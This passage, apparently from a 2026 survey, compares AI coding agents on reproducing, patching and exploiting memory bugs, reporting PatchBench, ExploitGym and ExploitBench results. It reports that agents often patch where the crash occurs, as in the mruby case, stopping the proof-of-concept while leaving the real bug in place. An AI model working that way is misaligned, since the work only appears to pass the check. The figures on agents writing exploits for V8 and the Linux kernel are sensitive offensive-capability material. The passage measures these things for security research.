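*PatchBench* raises the possibility that some of this success came from memory. About 25% of the patches from three agents were nearly the same as the fixes that developers had written years earlier. When the underlying models worked without an agent's tools and saw only the code around the bug, the average was 11%.

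Similarity between an agent's patch and the real fix is weak evidence of memorization. The right fix for a missing length check is often a single obvious line, which two programmers might write identically. An agent that can read the whole project may also write better patches, which would look more like the real ones. Le and colleagues add that memorization can't explain why so many patches stop the PoC but fail the developers' tests, because a model that had recalled the real fix should usually succeed at both.

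The other suspicion has better support. Agents often put their patch where the program crashes, even if the mistake is elsewhere. Ladle's maintainer could stop the crash by making `print_item` skip any ingredient that looks damaged. But the function that cancels the onion would still leave it on the list, where another part of Ladle might use it later. In 92 of the SEC-bench tasks, the developers had fixed a function that wasn't on the call stack. In 64% of those cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's patch changed a function on the stack and still stopped the PoC.

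In mruby, an agent's patch stopped the PoC without fixing the underlying bug. The mistake was in the compiler, but the crash came later, when mruby ran the compiled program. The agent only added a check where the crash occurred, so similar operations could still cause a memory error, and some programs could silently give wrong answers.

In the new benchmark's 213 tasks, the real fix is in a different place from the crash. To make memorized patches useless, the researchers moved each old bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. They tested every patch with other inputs that trigger the same bug, with harmless inputs and with the project's own tests. The table shows four of the 11 agents.

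| Agent and model | Stops the original PoC | Stops related crashes | Preserves behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |

On average, the 11 agents stopped the PoC in 83.1% of tasks but passed every check in only 45.3%, so judging patches by the PoC alone inflated the success rate 1.83-fold. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task barely changed the results. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

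The 59.2% probably understates how often GPT-5.6 Sol can fix an ordinary bug, because the researchers deliberately chose bugs that are hard to locate. Their behaviour check also requires the patched program to produce the same output as their reference patch, so it could reject a safe patch that handles an unusual file a little differently. In CyberGym-E2E, where patches had to pass the projects' tests but the bugs were more typical, the newest models scored 83% to 87%. The true rate for complete fixes to typical bugs is probably between 59.2% and those scores.

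Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, reports an even lower result. On its benchmark of real vulnerabilities, Claude Fable 5's fixes scored 59.8% for keeping the software working and only 19.0% for security. The company benefits if customers distrust fixes written by AI, which is a reason for some caution about its figures. PatchBench also found the opposite pattern, with the strongest agents losing more points on behaviour than on security, so which part of patching looks harder seems to depend on the tests.

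### From a crash to a working exploit

In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues gave the agent the source code, a description of the bug, and an input that triggers it, and asked for an exploit that runs code without permission. To prove success, the agent had to retrieve a secret value that it had no legitimate way to read. A second agent checked that the exploit used the intended bug.

The benchmark has 898 tasks. With standard defences off and a two-hour limit per task, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157, GPT-5.5 in 120 and GPT-5.4 in 54. The other four models each succeeded in 15 or fewer.

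| Target | Tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 (20.6%) | 71 (13.7%) |
| V8 | 185 | 38 (20.5%) | 27 (14.6%) |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6.2%) | 22 (11.4%) |
| All, defences off | 898 | 157 (17.5%) | 120 (13.4%) |
| All, defences on | 898 | 45 (5.0%) | 21 (2.3%) |

For the last row, Wang and colleagues turned the defences on and reran only the tasks that had succeeded without them. Most of the exploits no longer worked.

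The ordinary programs allow the closest comparison with reproduction, because most of their bugs come from CyberGym. GPT-5.5 reproduced 81.8% of CyberGym's bugs from a description and the source code. It exploited only 13.7% of the ordinary programs, even though it was given an input that triggered the bug.

Part of this gap may be due to the bugs rather than the agents. Wang and colleagues don't have a known exploit for every task, and some of the bugs may be impossible to exploit. If so, even a perfect agent would score below 100%, and nobody knows how far below. All the agents together, including some six-hour runs, exploited 239 of the 898.

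The grading rule also lowers the scores, because it counts only exploits of the intended vulnerability. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it used a different vulnerability. Counting these 90 would raise its success rate from 13.4% to 23.4%. The stricter figure understates the danger, since an attacker could use any vulnerability that works.

Exploits were also expensive. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task on average, or about $260 per success, while K-Repro cost about $7 per kernel bug it reproduced. The gap is very large, although the models, prices and bugs were different.

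Time limits matter for exploitation as they do for reproduction. When Wang and colleagues gave the models six hours, Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.

Models have improved quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 24.9% of the ExploitGym tasks within two hours and 33.7% within six, which still left about two thirds unsolved.

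ExploitBench scores triggering and exploitation on one scale, from reaching the faulty V8 code to running code of the attacker's choice. In the same announcement, Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, Mythos Preview 74.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 73.5% and GPT-5.5 47.9%. Agents get credit for partial progress, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.5% doesn't mean it completed exploits for nearly three quarters of the bugs. Partial credit probably explains why these scores are so much higher than those on ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), ExploitBench is the harder of the two because it leaves more defences enabled and gives the agent less information about the bug.

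In the original study, Mythos Preview triggered the bug in 37 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, so it must have lost most of the points it missed in the later stages.

Results on current browsers support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs in Chromium and Firefox, along with some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete, working exploit by itself. By August, the company's specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two unknown flaws in V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine, that together could bypass one of the engine's protective layers. OpenAI reported them to Google. The browser has other defences beyond that layer.

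### The ranking under each definition

SEC-bench ranked building the software as the easiest of its three steps. Most of the 2026 benchmarks supply a finished build, so they offer little new evidence on that step. One exception comes from the assembly of CyberGym-E2E, for which Shi and colleagues had an agent build each project's tests and get them running. This stage cut the number of candidates from about 1,200 to about 800. The agent couldn't always resolve compilation problems or find the tests, and sometimes it changed the build scripts too much. Agents can still fail to prepare old software, although this job involved more than compiling it.

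OpenAI says that patching has replaced discovery as the bottleneck in practice. It sells a product that writes patches, so it has an interest in this claim. The claim is about workload, not how often agents succeed. Agents now find so many flaws that software maintainers can't keep up. OpenAI adds that many of the thousands of reports maintainers receive are false alarms, so a working PoC is still useful for deciding which reports to take seriously.

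For memory errors in C and C++ software, the answer at the end of 2026 depends on the task as follows.

| What the agent has to do | Hardest step |
|---|---|
| Reproduce a well-described bug, then stop the PoC | Producing the PoC, by a fairly small margin |
| Reproduce a well-described bug, then fix it completely without changing other behaviour | Unclear, but probably patching if the mistake is far from the crash |
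| Find a bug without a report, then fix it | Finding and triggering the bug |
| Turn a known crash into an attack | Exploitation, by a wide margin |

The second row is the least certain, because no study has given the same agents both a reproduction task and a strict patching task on the same bugs. The first row may also not hold for browser engines. Even GPT-5.6 Sol failed to produce a PoC for more than a quarter of the browser-engine tasks, and there are no comparable scores for patches. For web applications, the direct comparisons are from 2025.

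In the first two rows, the agents had a good description of the bug. Most 2026 benchmarks give the agent either a clean description or none, so they don't measure how well current agents handle the incomplete and mistaken reports that Lee and colleagues blamed in 2025 for making reproduction difficult.
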